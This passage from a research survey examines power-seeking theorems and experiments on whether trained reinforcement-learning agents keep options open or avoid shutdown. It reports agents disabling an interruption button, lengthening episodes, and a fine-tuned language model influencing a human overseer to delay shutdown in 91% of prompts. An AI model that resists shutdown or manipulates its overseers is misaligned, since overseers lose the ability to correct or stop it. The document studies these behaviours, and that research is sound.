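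Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment in which the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the states of Dreamland as essentially the same, then we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

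Simplicity bias makes it plausible that a neural network treats many similar states as one outcome. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states that look nearly alike, and there are four other outcomes. If each state has its own reward, the best one is in Dreamland in 99.6% of reward assignments. But a network that cannot tell the Dreamland states apart, and always ends up in the same one, effectively chooses among five outcomes, and Dreamland is best in only 20% of assignments. Predicting such an agent's behaviour requires counting the outcomes it can distinguish and reach. That count depends on the agent's observations and training as well as the environment, so it can't be derived from the environment's symmetries alone.

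Two of Thorstad's other objections limit what the theorems can support. The first is that the theorems establish a tendency to keep options open or avoid shutdown, which is much weaker than a tendency to take power from humanity. The second is that they use simple forms of reinforcement learning to model agents described as capable enough to take that power.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that the theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces, but finds "something importantly right" in the idea that power is useful for many goals. It argues that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power, so knowing that the agent wants power does not help predict its choice. A simple example is the gridworld with positive coordinates on one side and negative ones on the other, where the theorem cannot rank the two branches. The paper argues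 that predictions are more reliable for agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A network might also learn such a large difference in options more easily than a choice between two fruits, although the paper's argument does not depend on how networks learn.

### Whether the reward is the agent's goal

Turner has raised a more basic objection to the 2021 theorems. They treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but in many algorithms the reward only controls how training changes the network. In a simple policy-gradient method, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then collects the return $G$ changes its parameters $w$ by

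$$\Delta w=\eta\,G\,\nabla_w\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The return scales the step, much as the learning rate $\eta$ does. A high return makes the action more likely in that state and, through the shared parameters, in states that look similar. The formula does not require the network to represent the reward or to pursue it in new situations. Turner has since concluded that the theorems on optimal policies are mathematically correct but have little practical relevance to trained networks.

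This objection applies less to the 2022 theorem, which treats the reward as an input to the training process. The theorem requires only that changing the reward changes the resulting behaviour in the right way, whatever the network represents internally. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that highly capable agents will pursue internal goals and that different rewards will give them different goals. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they prove and requires a separate argument.

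Krakovna and Kramar's result depends more heavily on the idea of a goal. An agent can behave as if it were maximizing some reward without explicitly representing it, which is a possible defence of using the idea. But a reward that researchers find after watching the agent only describes what it has done. To predict its behaviour, they need a reason to expect one compatible goal over another, and the CoinRun result would have been very unlikely if every compatible goal had been equally probable.

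*The Veto Variable* accepts the theorems within their assumptions but leaves open the empirical question of whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome. Researchers can test the narrower question of whether a training process is retargetable by training agents on permuted rewards and recording how often each agent keeps its options open.

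## Experiments on whether trained agents keep their options open

No published study appears to have trained deep reinforcement learning agents on many permutations of one reward and counted how often they keep their options open. The closest work either calculates how optimal agents would behave under many rewards or trains networks on only a few rewards.

### Power calculated for optimal agents

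*The Veto Variable* lists POWERplay among the measurements of power-seeking in reinforcement learning. Harris of Gladstone AI published this set of programs in 2022. The programs draw many random reward functions for a gridworld, calculate each cell's optimal value under each function, and average those values to get the cell's power.

On an open three-by-three grid, an agent in a corner can stay or move to two neighbouring cells, and an agent in the centre can stay or move to four. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is close to 0, only the next cell matters, so an agent with $k$ options has a power of $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.75 in the corner and 0.83 in the centre. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has the most power at junctions, while a far-sighted one has the most near the middle, where no cell is far away.

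This calculation does not involve a network. It assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for every sampled reward function. The reward of each cell is independent of its neighbours, so these functions contain as much high-frequency detail as low, and a trained network might find the optimal policy for only some of them. To measure the power of a trained agent, researchers would have to train it on each sampled reward function and average the returns it achieved. Krakovna and Kramar's result on trained agents is a mathematical proof rather than an experiment.

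### Agents trained on the wrong reward

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on rewards unrelated to the task. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. The recordings came from Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. The researchers replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Agents trained on these rewards kept the robot upright for longer than agents that copied the recorded behaviour. They found similar robustness with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

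This behavior has a different cause from the tendency that the theorems describe, although it looks similar because an upright robot can still reach many outcomes that a fallen one cannot. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means that they assign low values to actions that lead outside the recorded data. Recordings of failures tend to be short, so once an agent fails, it soon runs out of familiar states. Li and colleagues reproduced the effect in a gridworld with lava, using an algorithm that stores its values in a table. All three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which avoided the lava and reached the goal. The effect therefore does not require a neural network or its simplicity bias.

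The random rewards are also a weaker test than they seem. They average 0.5 per step, so if an agent gets no reward after falling, it collects more by staying upright longer. The researchers drew a new number for each recorded transition, so the rewards were mostly noise around a constant, not a fixed reward function that one could permute. The negated reward is better evidence because it penalizes successful movement.

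Pessimism does not always keep options open either. If the recordings covered only one corridor of a maze, a pessimistic agent would stay in that corridor regardless of how many rooms it could reach from there.

Agents that gather their own experience lack this form of caution, and some exploration methods have the opposite effect. One common method gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Minding Motivation* (2025) describes a case where agents with such a bonus stood next to deadly hazards because those situations were rare. It adds that how these bonuses affect behaviour is largely unknown.

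### Choosing how long an episode lasts

An agent that delays its own shutdown keeps later outcomes reachable. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) built gridworlds of up to five by five cells in which agents collect coins of different values. An episode ends after a set number of steps, but the agent can lengthen it by stepping on a button. In one example, the agent has two steps, enough to collect a coin worth 2. Pressing the button adds a third step, which lets the agent reach a coin worth 4.

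The study aimed to train agents that have no preference about episode length, and it used two measures. If $p_l$ is the probability that the agent's policy leads to an episode of length $l$, its neutrality is

$$-\sum_l p_l\log_2p_l.$$

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

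$$\sum_l p_l\,\frac{\mathbb E[C\mid l]}{\max\mathbb E[C\mid l]}.$$

Here $C$ is the discounted value of the coins, and the maximum is over all policies. In the example, an agent that always presses the button and collects the 4 has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0. An agent that never presses the button and always collects the 2 has the same scores, so neither measure shows which length an agent prefers.

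For comparison, Cullen and colleagues trained agents on a conventional reward equal to the value of each coin. They used PPO and A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, for 100 million steps on 976 gridworlds, and tested the agents on 200 gridworlds with new designs. The table also shows the agents they trained to be neutral:

| Agent | Usefulness, training | Usefulness, new | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, new |
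|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, conventional | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, trained to be neutral | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, trained to be neutral | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The conventional agents' choices of episode length were almost completely fixed. If neutrality were the same in every gridworld, a value that rounds to 0.000 would mean that the agent took the less likely length at most about once in 33,000 episodes. The study does not report how often the fixed choice was the longer episode. It shows one typical PPO agent, which pressed the button in a new gridworld with a probability near 1 and then usually went to the coin worth 4.

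In new gridworlds the conventional agents collected a much smaller share of the coins, but their choice of episode length was as fixed as before. This fixed choice doesn't show that they had learned to value long episodes, because any policy that takes one action with near certainty in each state has a neutrality of zero, even if it comes from an untrained network that always moves up.

The reward explains the choice in the example, since the longer episode gives a reward of 4 and the shorter one gives 2. Swapping the two coins would make the shorter episode better, unless the agent could reach both coins in the longer one. A small version of the missing experiment would make a set of such swaps and count how often the trained agent changed its choice to match.

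The reward also explains why the choice was so fixed. To train neutral agents, Cullen and colleagues ran each gridworld 32 times in a row and lowered the reward for lengths the agent had already chosen often. By the eleventh run, an agent that had always chosen the same length would earn 0.59 times the normal reward for choosing it again and 1.69 times for switching. The agent could not observe its earlier choices, so its best policy was to choose at random. Agents with the same network design, trained on this reward, varied their choice even in new gridworlds.

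This behaviour carried over to new gridworlds better when agents had trained on more gridworlds. After 20 million steps, neutral PPO agents trained on 34 gridworlds had a neutrality of 0.524 in new ones, compared with 0.805 for those trained on all 976. The researchers did not repeat this test with conventional rewards. They tried convolutional networks in pilot experiments, but compared only their training performance, not the lengths they chose.

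The study does give a rate for a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers fine-tuned on text descriptions of similar choices. After training on the conventional reward, the model chose the longer episode in all 1,000 test prompts. The more valuable coin always required the button, so the reward is again enough to explain the choice. In another 100 prompts, the model could raise the expected number of coins by influencing a human overseer to delay shutdown. It did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the model trained to be neutral.

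### A box in the corner

Earlier experiments tested whether agents preserve options when they aren't rewarded for doing so. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) placed a box between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it sideways and could still move it back. The goal is worth 50 points and each step costs 1. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this gridworld, the irreversible route earns 45 points and the reversible one 43.

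Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, for a million steps. Both agents learned to earn high rewards and ignored whether they could move the box back. The two-point difference in reward between the routes is enough to explain this. Leike and colleagues report average scores, not the share of episodes in which the box ended up in the corner. If both routes earned 45, the agents' choices would show whether exploration or the network favoured one of them.

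The two algorithms behaved differently in a second gridworld. The agent had to pass through a cell that stopped it half the time, and once stopped, it lost a point per step until the episode ended. It could avoid this by first detouring to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. Both agents used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, so network size does not explain the difference.

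The difference comes from how the algorithms learn. A2C learns from the rewards that follow its visits to the cell, including the rewards after an interruption, so it learns to expect less reward there. Rainbow learns a separate value for each action. An interruption replaces the agent's move with a different action, so it does not lower the estimated value of moving on toward the goal. Rainbow therefore values the cell as if interruptions never happened. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from the action that the interruption forced, not the one the agent had selected.

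### Fragile patterns in SafeLife

These gridworlds offer only one option to preserve. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) has larger levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, but they are fragile, and an agent that disturbs one may destroy it permanently. The side-effect score compares the green cells with what they would have been without the agent. It is 0 if the agent leaves them alone and 1 if it destroys them all.

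With PPO and no penalty for side effects, the average score was 0.35 on one building task and 0.27 or 0.28 on three other building and removal tasks. It was 0.62 on a navigation task, where the agent only had to reach an exit and the easiest route often led through green patterns. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents began to focus on their tasks, then leveled off even though performance kept improving. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the remaining damage partly to mistakes but mostly to rewards that give the agent no reason to be careful.

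Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, repeated the building task with two algorithms, different amounts of training and levels of varying difficulty:

| Agent | Levels passed | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 71% | 0.24 |
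| Random actions | 10% | 0.69 |

Random actions did by far the most damage, so acting less randomly may explain much of the improvement early in training. PPO agents that explored more of the board also tended to do more damage. But the least damaging agent passed almost no levels, so a low damage score may mean only that an agent did very little.

A uniformly random agent does not show which behaviour the network is biased towards. An untrained policy network may repeat one action, which could leave most green patterns intact, but neither study measured this.

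Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the role of the reward more directly. They generated a second, random reward function and trained a network to estimate its Q-values, $Q_{\text{aux}}$. They then trained PPO on the task reward minus a penalty:

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\left|Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\text{do nothing})\right|.$$

The penalty is large when an action changes how well the agent could pursue the random reward. On three building tasks, agents with the penalty caused 28%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as ordinary PPO agents. On a removal task, they caused about three quarters as many. All the policies used the same convolutional network design, so changing the reward was enough to make them preserve more. But the penalty applies equally when an action improves the agent's ability to pursue the random reward, so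 it does not reward keeping options open in general.

Surprisingly, a single random reward was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value for many rewards at once. Their best random reward came from a network that compressed each screen to a single number, while a random weighting of the pixels of a shrunken screen worked less well on most tasks. More complex random rewards were harder to learn and usually led to more side effects. This fits the idea that networks can learn only some random rewards in the available time, but the researchers did not measure the frequencies of the value functions.

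None of these studies compares the side effects of different network designs under the same reward and algorithm. Such a comparison would have to account for differences in ability. Wainwright and Eckersley note that their navigation agents had no memory and often got stuck in loops at obstacles. A network with memory might reach the exit sooner and disturb fewer patterns on the way, even if it had no greater tendency to preserve options.
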